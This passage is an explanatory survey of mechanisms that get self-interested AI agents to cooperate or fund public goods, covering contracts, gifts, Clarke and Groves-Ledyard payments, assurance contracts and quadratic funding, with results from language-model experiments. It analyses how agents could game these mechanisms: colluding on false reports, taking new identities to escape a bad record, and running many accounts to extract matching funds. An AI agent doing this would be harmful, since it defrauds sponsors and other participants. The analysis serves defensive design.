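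This result relies on agents accepting any offer that improves their payoffs. If they respond simultaneously and each expects another to refuse, no agent gains by accepting, and mutual defection is again an equilibrium. The result can also fail if several agents can propose contracts, because one may choose a contract that strengthens its position in the next negotiation at the group's expense. Limiting the payments can make the division fairer, but it may reduce welfare.

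In experiments with two, four and eight agents, ordinary training with contracts worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but did worse in the larger river-cleaning groups. The researchers suspected that agents were choosing contracts before they had learned how to behave under them. They therefore used a method called MOCA, in which agents first practise under randomly drawn contracts and then learn which contracts to propose and accept.

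In the harvesting, cleaning and traffic games, this method at least roughly matched a single controller that chose every agent's actions to maximise total reward. The exception was harvesting with two agents, where selfish training did best because the agents rarely got in each other's way. The researchers had decided in advance what each contract would reward or penalise, and the agents chose only the amount, so the experiments do not show that such agents could work out for themselves what a contract should cover.

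### Gifts and learned rewards

Agents can also reward one another without an agreement. In gifting, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020, agents can give part of their reward to others at any time. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves that when a game is played once, gifting creates no new equilibria in which agents choose their actions without randomising. An agent always keeps more by giving nothing, so in the prisoner's dilemma neither player has a reason to cooperate in the hope of a gift.

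Gifts can still affect which equilibrium learning agents reach. In these researchers' stag hunt, agents get 2 each for hunting together and 1 for foraging, while an agent that hunts alone loses between 2 and 10. Early in training, agents experiment with gifts, which can make hunting less risky. More pairs then learn to hunt together, and they stop giving once they have learned. In repeated games, gifts may also create new equilibria, because an agent can make its later behaviour depend on receiving one.

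Other designs change how gifts are funded or what they are for. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes a version where each agent has a separate budget for gifts, so giving does not reduce its own reward, though someone has to fund the budget. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent gives others a share of its reward that depends on an estimate of their relationship. This resembles reward exchange with shares that change over time. A selfish owner would have little reason to adopt it.

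*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) gives agents a selfish reason to reward each other. Each agent learns how the rewards it gives change the others' behaviour, and adjusts them to increase its own reward from the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could give B 1.5 of its own reward for cooperating. Cooperating lowers B's reward by 1 and raises A's by 2, so after the transfer each gains 0.5. An agent that considered only the current round would keep the 1.5, but one that takes B's learning into account can predict that B would soon stop cooperating.

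*D3C* (2020) points out that each agent needs access to the others' policies and rewards to make such predictions. Competing owners are unlikely to allow that. The same paper found that, contrary to the original result, ordinary learning agents did well without payments on the simplified river-cleaning game used to test the method. Success in that game is therefore weak evidence that learned payments solve a hard dilemma.

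*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that research on gifting treats gifts only as numbers added to a reward. Deployed agents might instead transfer computing time or access rights, which may be worth less to the receiver than to the giver.

### The limits of one-sided promises

A promise to pay could be binding even if the other agent never agreed to it. Jackson and Wilkie (*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, 2000; final version 2005) analysed games in which players first make binding offers of payments that depend on everyone's actions. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even if the players know all the payoffs and making offers costs nothing.

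To see why, suppose a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma earns 3.5 instead of 3. A commits to paying B slightly more than 1 for cooperating, and then defects. B cooperates because the payment exceeds the 1 it would get by defecting too. A keeps almost 2.5, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. B cannot prevent this with a promise of its own, because A can also commit to returning whatever B pays. B could exploit A in the same way, so each agent needs about 2.5 to give up the scheme, but two cooperators have only 4 to share.

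Tewolde and colleagues cite this research as showing that one-sided promises do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but whether they do depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earns 3, A earns slightly less than 2 under the scheme. Two agents can then sustain cooperation by each promising to compensate the other after defecting alone.

Requiring consent avoids the problem, because A's offer has no effect unless B accepts it. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can achieve more efficiency, of a certain type, by taking turns making binding offers than by making them simultaneously.

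### Enforcement between deployed agents

In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, agents cannot break a contract, because its payments are part of their rewards. A deployed agent could refuse to pay, or its owner could shut it down before the payment was due. A platform can reduce this risk by collecting deposits in advance. If it detects a lone defection in the prisoner's dilemma with probability *q* and gives the defector's deposit *d* to the victim, cooperation is dominant when *q* × *d* is greater than 1. A platform that catches half of these defections therefore needs deposits of more than 2.

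A contract can respond to differences in what agents did only if its enforcer can see them. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract can be much simpler if the resulting state of the environment always shows which agent departed from the plan. When two coding agents work on the same software, a fault may not show which of them caused it.

The other mechanisms also depend on things that a platform would have to provide:

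| Mechanism | What the platform has to provide | How an agent might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Lasting identities and an uncertain end | Defect, leave and return under a new name |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and accurate shared records | Change its name or arrange false records |
| Mediation | A fixed public rule and control over delegated actions | Delegate, then act through another account |
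| Contracts | Evidence of actions and a way to collect payments | Hide a defection or refuse to pay |

Reputation is especially vulnerable to agents that take new names to escape a bad record. If the chance of another round is 0.8 and agents trust newcomers, defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating once defectors can hide their past from more than 37.5% of later partners. A platform could make identities hard to replace, or require larger deposits from agents without a history.

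Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" listing a mechanism's infrastructure requirements, guarantees, test results and known failures. The tests would need to include misleading information. In a later experiment, Tewolde and other researchers gave language models a score for how similar their decisions were to a partner's. The models generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or a random control.

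## Deciding how much of a public good to provide

A contract can require agents to contribute to a shared test suite, but someone first has to decide how large the suite should be. The best amount of a public good depends on how much each agent values it, and the designer often has to learn this from agents that have reason to misreport it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, everyone can see which outcome is best for the group.

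### The best amount and the right prices

In 1954, Paul Samuelson stated the condition for the best amount of a public good. All agents use the same unit, so its value to the group is the sum of its values to each agent. The group should keep adding units until that sum falls to the cost of one more unit.

Suppose agents A and B share a test suite, and each hour of work on it costs 10. After *q* hours, further work is worth 12 − *q* an hour to A and 8 − *q* to B. The sum, 20 − 2*q*, falls to 10 after five hours, so five hours is the best amount. Alone, A would buy only two hours of work, and B would buy none.

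In 1919, Erik Lindahl proposed charging each agent a price per unit equal to what the last unit is worth to it. Here A would pay 7 an hour and B would pay 3, which together cover the cost of 10. At these prices, both agents want the same amount, five hours.

The designer needs to know the agents' values to set these prices. If B claims that work is worth 2 less an hour than it really is, the group buys four hours, and B's price falls from 3 to 2. The table shows each agent's total value from the work minus what it pays, with A's figure first:

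| | B is honest | B understates by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 12.5, 12.5 | 8, 16 |
| **A understates by 2** | 16, 8 | 10.5, 10.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if both agents understate, they buy only three hours of work.

If the agents instead split the cost equally regardless of their reports, each pays 5 per hour, so A wants seven hours and B wants three. A then has reason to exaggerate its value, and B still has reason to understate its own.

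### Charging agents for changing the decision

Edward Clarke published a solution in 1971. Suppose three agents are considering a project that costs 90, which they would share equally. They value it at 60, 25 and 20, so after paying 30 each, their net values are 30, −5 and −10. The Clarke pivot mechanism works as follows:

1. Each agent reports its net value.
2. The group builds the project if the reports add up to more than zero. Here they add up to 15, so it builds.
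3. For each agent, the platform checks what the group would have decided on the other agents' reports alone.
4. An agent that changed the decision is called pivotal, and pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the others, according to their reports.

| Agent | Net value | Sum of the others' reports | Decision without it | Tax | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −15 | Don't build | 15 | 15 |
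| 2 | −5 | 20 | Build | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | −10 | 25 | Build | 0 | −10 |

Agent 1 cannot change its tax, because the other two agents' reports fix it at 15. Any report above 15 gets the project built, and any report below 15 prevents it. An honest report of 30 therefore gives agent 1 what it wants. If its net value were only 12, it would not want the project at a tax of 15, and an honest report would prevent it. Agent 3 could block the project by reporting less than −25, but it would then pay a tax of 25 to avoid a loss of 10. The same reasoning applies whatever the other agents report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

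Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the general formula. If *vⱼ*(*x*) is agent *j*'s reported value for decision *x*, and *x*\* is the decision with the highest total, agent *i* pays

*tᵢ* = max*ₓ* Σ *vⱼ*(*x*) − Σ *vⱼ*(*x*\*)

where both sums leave out agent *i*. The first term is the best the others could have done without agent *i*, and the second is what they get. After the tax, an honest agent's gain is the total welfare of the group minus a term that it cannot influence. This is the difference reward again, except that the platform computes it from reports instead of measuring the result. Theodore Groves showed in 1973 that any function of the others' reports can replace the first term without affecting honesty. Economists call the whole family Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms, and William Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins and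 pays the second-highest bid, also belongs to it.

The argument assumes that agents measure the project and the payments in the same units, and that they care about the payments. It still holds if some agents lose from the project. Agents 2 and 3 would both have been better off without it, so the platform must be able to make them pay their shares.

A designer can reduce this problem by choosing better cost shares before asking for reports. If the shares were 51, 21 and 18 instead of 30 each, the net values would be 9, 4 and 2. All three agents would gain, and none would be pivotal or pay a tax. The designer could estimate suitable shares from usage logs, for example, though agents that know this may use the good less to lower their shares. A poor estimate would not change the decision, since the net values always add up to the total value minus 90.

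### Why the tax cannot simply go back to the agents

Agent 1's tax of 15 is collected on top of the project's cost. If the platform shares it equally among the three agents, each receives 5, and honest reporting is no longer the best choice. Agent 3 can report −20 instead of −10. The total is then 5, so the project still goes ahead, but agent 1's tax rises to 25 and agent 3's share rises from 5 to 8.33. If agent 2 also reports −20, the total falls to −10 and the group rejects a project worth 15.

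*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that rebates preserve honesty if each agent's rebate depends only on the other agents' reports. Some VCG mechanisms can return part of the money this way. In this example, the platform can return none of it if rebates cannot be negative and the platform must never pay out more than it collects. Agent 3's rebate cannot depend on its own report, and if it had reported 10, nobody would have been pivotal and there would have been no tax to fund a rebate, so its rebate must be zero. Similar reasoning rules out rebates for agents 1 and 2. The platform therefore has to destroy the money or give it to someone outside the group.

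Dominant strategies also don't protect against agents that coordinate their reports. Suppose agents 2 and 3 both report −40. The total falls to −50 and the group does not build. Removing just one of these reports would raise the total only to −10, so neither agent is pivotal, and together they block the project without paying a tax. Agent 1 could get the project built by reporting more than 80, but would then pay a tax of 80 for something worth 30 to it.

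These false reports form a Nash equilibrium, but each colluding agent takes a risk. If agent 3 reports −40 and agent 2 reports honestly, the project still fails and agent 3 owes 25. Agent 2 neither gains nor loses by breaking the agreement. An agent with two accounts could avoid this risk by submitting both false reports itself.

### Which properties conflict

In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that if agents can have any values, only Groves's family of mechanisms always reaches the best decision while making honesty a dominant strategy. They also showed that no mechanism in this family, including Clarke's with its wasted tax, always balances the budget.

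A case with two agents shows why. Suppose A and B each report a net value of 1 or −1. In a Groves mechanism, each agent receives the other's reported value if the group builds, plus an adjustment that depends only on the other's report. Write *a*₊ and *a*₋ for A's adjustment when B reports 1 or −1, and *b*₊ and *b*₋ for B's adjustment when A reports 1 or −1. The platform pays out the following totals:

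| A reports | B reports | Total paid to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 + *a*₊ + *b*₊ |
| −1 | −1 | *a*₋ + *b*₋ |
| 1 | −1 | *a*₋ + *b*₊ |
| −1 | 1 | *a*₊ + *b*₋ |

A balanced budget requires every total to be zero. Adding the first two rows then shows that the four adjustments sum to −2, while adding the last two shows that they sum to 0, so no set of adjustments can balance the budget in every row.

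One way around this problem is to make honesty the best choice on average instead of in every case. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, proposed paying each agent the expected effect of its report on the others. Suppose A and B each have an equal and independent chance of gaining 3 or losing 1 from a project, and they build it if their reported values add up to more than zero. If A reports 3, they always build, which gives B an average of 1. If A reports −1, they build only when B reports 3, which gives B an average of 1.5. B therefore pays A 1 or 1.5 depending on A's report, and A pays B by the same rule. The money only moves between them, so the budget balances.

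Before subtracting what it owes the other agent, an agent that gains 3 from the project now expects 4 from an honest report and 3 from a false one. An agent that loses 1 expects 1 from an honest report and 0 from a false one. But if A finds out that B will report 3, the project will go ahead whatever A reports. Even if A gains 3, it does better by reporting −1 and collecting the extra 0.5. The mechanism therefore works only if the designer and the agents have the right expectations and the agents cannot see one another's reports.

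As Novikov notes, this method generally cannot guarantee that agents will take part voluntarily. In the example, an agent that loses 1 expects to pay the other agent 1.25. This leaves it with an expected loss of 0.25, so it would refuse to take part if it could.

Groves and John Ledyard balanced the budget in a different way in 1977, by requiring only that the best amount be a Nash equilibrium. In their mechanism, agent *i* requests an amount *mᵢ*, and the group provides the sum of all requests. With *n* agents, where *n* is at least three, agent *i* pays

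total cost / *n* + (*γ*/2) × [(*n* − 1)/*n* × (*mᵢ* − average of the others' requests)² − variance of the others' requests]

The first term is an equal share of the cost. The squared term penalises an agent for differing from the others, and *γ* sets the size of the penalty. The variance term, which doesn't depend on the agent's own request, returns the money from these penalties.

Suppose three agents share a good that costs 9 a unit, and at the best amount, 12 units, the last unit is worth 5, 3 and 1 to them. If *γ* is 1, the equilibrium requests are 6, 4 and 2. The first agent would like more, because an extra unit is worth 5 to it and its share of the cost is 3, but asking for more would raise its penalty by 2 a unit. The third agent would like less, but asking for less would raise its penalty by the same amount. The three marginal penalties cancel out, so the values of the last unit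 add up to its cost, as Samuelson's condition requires. The agents pay 38, 32 and 38, which covers the cost of 108. The third agent pays as much as the first for a good whose last unit it values far less, so this mechanism doesn't guarantee voluntary participation either.

Novikov describes a related scheme for dividing a fixed resource, such as a computing budget. Each agent proposes a complete division, the group uses the average of the proposals, and agents pay penalties for disagreeing with it. The only Nash equilibrium is the division with the highest social welfare.

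In 1990, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that the participation problem becomes serious in large groups. Suppose 100 agents each value a project at 3 or 0, with equal and independent chances, and the project costs 100. At least 34 agents will value it at 3 more than 99.9% of the time, so the group should almost always build. But an agent that values the project at 0 will not agree to any rule under which it expects to pay something. An agent that values it at 3 can claim to value it at 0, and a single report changes the chance of building by at most about 8 percentage points, averaged over the agents. An agent that values the project at 3 will therefore pay at most about 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 on average rather than lie. On average, half of the agents value the project at 3, so the platform can collect at most about 0.12 per agent. Building costs 1 per agent, so a mechanism that covers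 its costs can build at most about 12% of the time. With 10,000 agents and the same cost per agent, the limit is about 1.2%.

### Which mechanisms people learn to play

An efficient equilibrium is useful only if agents reach it. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) tested five public goods mechanisms on people who played repeatedly without knowing each other's values. They behaved much like agents that choose the best reply to the average of the last few rounds, a rule similar to fictitious play.

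Voluntary contributions and the Groves–Ledyard mechanism both converged close to equilibrium, although the equilibrium for voluntary contributions is free riding. *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2011) describes the Walker mechanism as one of several designed to achieve Lindahl outcomes in Nash equilibrium, but the mechanism did not reliably converge and often left players with less than they started with. A proportional tax mechanism did not converge either. A version of VCG in which the group chose an amount, rather than just whether to build, was the most efficient of the five.

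But only about half of the decisions in that VCG mechanism were honest. Most of the others earned the player just as much as an honest report would have. Earlier experiments that Healy summarises found less honesty when players chose only whether to build. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac found that only 10% of reports were honest, and 13 of their 20 subjects never reported their true value. Kawagoe and Mori raised the share to 47% by giving people a table of payoffs. Cason and colleagues used pairs of players to compare choosing whether to build with choosing an amount. Half the pairs were honest when deciding whether to build, and 81% were honest when choosing an amount in a version where honesty was strictly the best report.

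In the Clarke example, agent 1 ends up with 15 whether it reports 16, 30 or 1,000, so a person or program that learns only from its own payoffs has no reason to settle on 30. This is harmless when the decision would be the same anyway, but exaggerated reports change the other agents' taxes and can lead to the wrong decision when values change. Agents trained by reinforcement learning should therefore more reliably learn to report their true values when every error in a report lowers their payoff, for example because the amount provided varies continuously with the reports.

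Another problem with mechanisms that rely on Nash equilibrium is that agents can keep overreacting to one another. *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (Chen and Gazzale, 2004) studies how to prevent this in a game about pollution rather than a public good. A producer's output harms a second player. The producer announces a per-unit subsidy to pay the second player, and the second player announces a per-unit tax for the producer to pay. Both players pay a penalty if the two prices differ, and the researchers varied the second player's penalty rate, *β*. The equilibrium price is 16 for every *β*.

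The producer's best reply is always to match the second player's price. The second player's best reply depends on *β*. If the producer announces 20, which is 4 too high, then by the researchers' formulas the best reply is:

| *β* | Second player's best price | Response to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | Moves the opposite way |
| 18 | 15.9 | Hardly reacts |
| 20 | 16 | Does not react |
| 40 | 17 | Moves part of the way with it |

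When *β* is at least 20, the game is supermodular, which means that a higher choice by one player never makes a higher choice less attractive to another. If a supermodular game has only one equilibrium, many kinds of learner reach it. In the experiment, people converged much better when *β* was at or near 20 than when it was far below. Raising *β* from 18 to 20 did not significantly improve convergence, and neither did raising it to 40. The result for 18 fits the table, which shows that a player barely overreacts at that value.

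The parameter *γ* has a similar role in the Groves–Ledyard mechanism. When another agent requests more, a further unit becomes less valuable, so an agent has a reason to request less. But the average request also rises, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to request more. The second effect is at least as strong as the first if *γ* is at least *n* times the rate at which an agent's marginal value falls per unit. Chen and Gazzale cite experiments in which the mechanism converged reliably with a high penalty. *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision* (Chen and Tang, 1998) likewise concludes that people need to lose something by deviating from equilibrium if they are to learn it, so good incentives and a balanced budget are not enough. Before deployment, a designer can change one agent's report and check whether the others' best replies magnify the change.

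### Language models in truthful mechanisms

Recent tests of language models in truthful mechanisms use auctions and school matching. In Vickrey's sealed-bid auction, the winner pays the loss that winning causes the next bidder, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy for the same reason that reporting truthfully is in Clarke's mechanism.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with human bidders. People usually bid above their value in this auction, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid below theirs. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost exactly its value. Human experiments may therefore be a poor guide to the direction of a model's errors.

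Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether a different interface would help. In the sealed version, three bidders with values between 0 and 49 each submitted one bid. In the clock version, the price rose in small steps, and each bidder decided at every step whether to stay or leave. The winner pays the same price in either version if everyone follows the best strategy. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value:

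| Model | Sealed bid | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Errors of this size could change the decision about a public good, because the platform adds the reports together. In the Clarke example, honest reports total 15. If each of the three agents understated its value by 5.3, the total would be −0.9 and the group would reject the project.

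The clock makes the best strategy obvious in a precise sense. At each price below its value, the worst that can happen to a bidder that stays and follows the strategy is at least as good as the best that can happen if it leaves. Clarke's mechanism fails this test. Depending on what the others report, an honest report of 30 might gain agent 1 nothing, and a report of 50 might get it the project with no tax. To see that honesty is never worse, the agent has to compare the two reports for each combination of reports the others might make.

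Zhu and colleagues also found that explaining the possible payoffs or why honesty was safe helped. In the matching task, explaining why honesty was safe reduced errors in the models' rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking the models to plan ahead or think about what others believed made them worse overall. A designer using Clarke's mechanism could similarly tell agents that their report affects whether the project goes ahead but not the size of any tax they pay. The researchers chose these older models because those still made mistakes, and report that more capable ones were already nearly truthful.

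Agents can misreport their values and still produce a good result. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a similar auction 30 times with each of two Llama models. The bidder with the highest value won every time. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid always equaled the bidder's value, while Llama 3.1 8B's did only once. In the paper's example, the highest value is 90 and the next is 65, so bids can be well off without changing the winner. This is a small preprint, but it gives designers reason to compare agents' reports with known values as well as checking the decisions.

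*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that an LLM's preferences can change with its prompt, so it may have no single true value to report. It claims to prove that under any VCG payments, some assignment of prompts makes an honest report strictly worse than some other report. How much this matters depends on whose value the designer wants to know. If an agent reports for an owner whose value is stable, a report that changes with the prompt's wording is the agent's error, and the payments still give the owner a reason to correct it.

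### Choosing what to give up

A designer who owns all the agents and can measure their payoffs doesn't need any of these mechanisms, because a team reward gives nobody a reason to lie. For agents with different owners, the choice depends mainly on who can collect money and what the agents know:

| Setting | What to give up | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| The platform can require payment, an outsider can take the tax, and agents cannot coordinate reports | A balanced budget | Clarke's mechanism |
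| Payments must balance, and everyone has good information about how values are distributed | Honesty as a dominant strategy | Expected-externality payments |
| Payments must balance, and the same agents decide repeatedly | Honesty as a dominant strategy | The Groves–Ledyard mechanism with a strong penalty |
| Agents can coordinate reports or open extra accounts | A guarantee of the best amount | A fixed budget based on independent measurements |
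| Owners can refuse to pay, and the group is large | A guarantee of the best amount | A voluntary funding scheme |

A large group may lose little money by giving up a balanced budget, because an agent pays Clarke's tax only if its own net value is large enough to reverse the decision. This is unlikely when the total net value is far from zero. The tax matters more in small groups and close decisions. Whoever receives it should not control the reports or the list of agents, because a platform that kept the money could profit by faking opposition to a popular project.

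Coordination is harder to rule out among software agents, especially when copies of one model work for different owners and may make the same false report without communicating. A fixed budget will often be somewhat too large or too small, but agents cannot change it through their reports. If agents can communicate freely and the designer has a rough estimate of the good's value, a fixed budget may be a better choice than a mechanism that finds the exact amount only when everyone reports independently.

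## Getting agents to contribute voluntarily to a public good

If owners can refuse to pay a tax, the designer has to give their agents a reason to contribute. The least demanding way is a contract that returns everyone's money if too few agents sign. Other methods need somebody to risk paying a bonus, a sponsor to match contributions, or agents that will pay to punish free riders.

### Assurance contracts

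Suppose ten agents each value a shared test suite at 10, and a developer can build it for 60. Under an assurance contract, each agent can pledge 8. The pledges bind only if a stated number of agents sign; otherwise, everyone who pledged gets their money back.

If all ten have to sign, nobody can free ride, because a single refusal stops the project. An agent that signs gets 10 − 8 = 2 if the other nine also sign, and 0 otherwise. Refusing always gives 0, so signing is a weakly dominant strategy. But if an agent expects somebody else to refuse, it expects 0 either way, so everyone refusing is also an equilibrium. Even the small effort of reading the contract could then put an agent off signing. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, likewise warn that assurance contracts can leave valuable projects unfunded because contributors fail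 to coordinate.

### Paying the signers if the contract fails

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, removes the bad equilibrium by paying signers when a contract fails. If the developer promises each signer a bonus of 1, an agent's payoffs are:

| Other agents who sign | Payoff if it signs | Payoff if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 2 | 0 |
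| Eight or fewer | 1 | 0 |

Signing is now strictly dominant. All ten agents sign, the developer collects 80 for work that costs 60, and nobody receives the bonus. The developer only needs to be able to pay the bonuses and to know that every agent values the suite at more than 8.

However, requiring every signature makes the contract fragile. If each agent has a 5% chance of missing the offer, all ten sign 60% of the time. With 100 agents, all sign only 0.6% of the time, and the developer nearly always pays about 95 bonuses.

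With ten agents, the developer could lower the threshold to eight signatures, which would still bring in 64. But this brings back free riding:

| Other agents who sign | Payoff if it signs | Payoff if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Eight or nine | 2 | 10 |
| Seven | 2 | 0 |
| Six or fewer | 1 | 0 |

If eight others sign, an agent now does best by refusing. In every equilibrium without randomisation, exactly eight agents sign and two free ride, so the agents need some way to settle which two. If they have none and all sign with the same probability, each signs about 66% of the time in equilibrium, and the contract succeeds only about 29% of the time. When Panickssery offered readers a real contract of this kind, at $20 each, for a piece of writing, a commenter raised the same issue by pointing to an equilibrium in which exactly ten people accept.

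Agents must also believe that the developer will enforce the threshold of ten. If nine agents sign, the developer could still build the suite for a profit of 12 instead of paying out 9 in bonuses. The signers would agree, since each would get 2 instead of 1. An agent that foresees this will not sign, and will use the suite for free. The developer needs a way to commit to the rule, such as escrow software that automatically refunds the money if fewer than ten sign.

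Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) argue in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* that Tabarrok's result depends on the good's value jumping at one exact level of funding, and that the scheme can leave the good badly underfunded if its value rises smoothly. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more practical problem of finding many people who all value a good above some minimum. It suggests that advanced AI might do better by predicting what agents want and reading the code of open-source agents.

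Experiments with people are promising. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites a test by Cason and Zubrickas in which these contracts increased the provision of public goods. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas later offered the bonus only to early contributors, which encouraged others to follow. Summarizing this research, Cason and colleagues report that such designs nearly doubled the rate of successful campaigns and could pay for themselves even after the cost of failures. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) show in *Signaling Quality* that a bonus can also signal quality. Offering one costs little for a developer with a good project, who rarely expects to pay it.

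### Matching contributions

A sponsor can encourage contributions by adding money to them. In the simplest scheme, the sponsor adds a fixed amount for each unit given. New York City, for example, matched small donations to local election campaigns at six to one. The right ratio is hard to choose. In the earlier example of agents A and B, an hour of work on a test suite costs 10 and the best amount is five hours, but A alone buys only two. With one-for-one matching, an hour costs A only 5, so A buys seven hours, which is too many. Adding 3 for every 7 that A pays would lead A to buy five hours, but the sponsor would have to know A's values to choose that ratio. B's values don't affect the result in any of these cases, because B never contributes.

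Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl propose a rule that makes the match depend on how many agents contribute. If agent *i* gives *cᵢ*, the project receives

funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*cₙ*)²

Under this rule, now usually called quadratic funding, ten gifts of 1 give a project 10² = 100, of which the sponsor pays 90. A single gift of 10 gives it only 10, and the sponsor adds nothing. The largest subsidies therefore go to projects with many small contributors, where the temptation to free ride is greatest.

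The argument for the rule is that it leads selfish agents to fund the best amount. If *S* is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, increasing *cᵢ* slightly raises funding by *S*/√*cᵢ* per unit given. An agent keeps giving until the funding added by another unit is worth exactly 1 to it. At that point, it values another unit of funding at √*cᵢ*/*S*, which is its share of *S*. The agents' shares add up to 1, so another unit of funding is worth exactly 1 to the group as a whole, which is Samuelson's condition for the best amount.

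In the example with A and B, five hours of work cost 50, and at that point another unit of money spent on the work is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. A gives 0.7² × 50 = 24.5, B gives 0.3² × 50 = 4.5, and the sponsor adds the remaining 21, without anyone having to ask either agent for its values.

This result requires that the agents do not care about the sponsor's money and that the sponsor has enough for every match. If the agents have to finance the match themselves, they take that cost into account, and the good may be underfunded. For a sponsor with a fixed budget, Buterin and colleagues suggest giving a weight *α* to the quadratic formula and 1 − *α* to the plain sum of the gifts. With *α* = 0.1, ten gifts of 1 produce 10 + 9 = 19 instead of 100. In a large group, agents then stop contributing when another unit of funding is still worth about 10 to the group, so a tight budget removes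 much of the benefit.

The good's value also has to rise smoothly as funding increases, with diminishing returns. If a test suite is useless until it is half finished, no agent will contribute unless it expects others to. Buterin and colleagues would let agents withdraw their contributions until the project reaches a threshold, which amounts to adding an assurance contract.

### One agent posing as ten

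Quadratic funding also assumes that each contributor is a separate agent. An agent that wants to give 10 to a project can open ten accounts and give 1 from each. The project then receives 100 instead of 10. If the agent also controls the project, it gains 90 at the sponsor's expense.

A smaller match reduces this profit but does not remove it. Buterin and colleagues calculate that with *α* = 0.1, an agent posing as 20 people doubles its money, and that fraud is profitable only with more than 1/*α* = 10 identities. But they leave out the unmatched part of their formula. When it is included, 20 gifts of 1 return 58 instead of 40, and even two gifts of 1 return 2.2. An agent therefore profits from using two or more identities if they cost nothing to create.

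Real groups can collude in the same way, but their members have a reason to cheat each other. In Buterin and colleagues' example, also with *α* = 0.1, 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, which receives $1,000,000. They split it equally, for a profit of $9,000 each. A member who secretly gives nothing reduces their own share from $10,000 to $9,801 but saves $1,000, for a net gain of $801. The conspiracy is a public goods game too, and free riding may cause it to collapse.

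This protection disappears when one owner controls all 100 accounts, since no account has interests of its own. Software agents make this easy. Someone who wants 100 human accomplices has to recruit and pay them, but an owner can start 100 copies of an agent, give each an account and have each write a different explanation for its gift. Even an honest owner may have many agents with real jobs on the platform, so the formula should count owners rather than agents.

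Charging a fee for each account is not enough. A fee of 50 would stop the attack with ten gifts of 1, because the fees would total 500 and the profit before fees would be only 90. But with ten gifts of 100, the profit before fees would be 9,000. Buterin and colleagues consider identity checks essential. They also recommend auditing small groups that receive large sums, with fines high enough to make up for undetected fraud.

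Another defence is to pay less for pairs of contributors who regularly support the same projects. A platform can do this because the match is a sum over pairs. With gifts of 1, each pair adds 2, so the 45 pairs among ten contributors account for the match of 90. Gitcoin, which has used quadratic funding for open-source software since 2019, has adopted identity checks and discounts for similar patterns of giving. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), which reports results from a crowdfunding platform, cites Gitcoin's guide to attacking and defending the mechanism. These discounts may work less well for software agents, because copies of one model that honestly work for different owners may choose the same projects and look like a single attacker.

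### Punishing free riders

Contributors can also enforce cooperation themselves. In 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which people played the four-player public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In some rounds, players could see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce another player's earnings. In groups that stayed together, average contributions in the final round were about 18 tokens with punishment and 3 without it. People also punished free riders when groups changed every round, even though others would usually benefit if the free rider contributed more later.

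Selfish agents would have trouble sustaining punishment. In many later versions of the game, a punisher spends 1 token to remove 3. A free rider gains 12 tokens by keeping its 20, so the others must spend more than 4 between them to make free riding unprofitable. If the free rider then starts contributing, each of the others earns 8 more per round. One agent could spend 5 tokens and recover them in the next round, but it would do better to let another agent punish. Punishment is therefore itself a public good that agents can free ride on. In a known last round, a selfish agent has no reason to punish.

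### Language models that can choose to punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether language models would pay for enforcement. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to contribute within their group. Members of the group with sanctions could keep another 20 tokens or spend any of them to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. The researchers shuffled the agents' labels every round so that no agent could build a reputation.

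In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows are reasoning models, and "low", "medium" and "high" are settings for how much o3-mini reasons:

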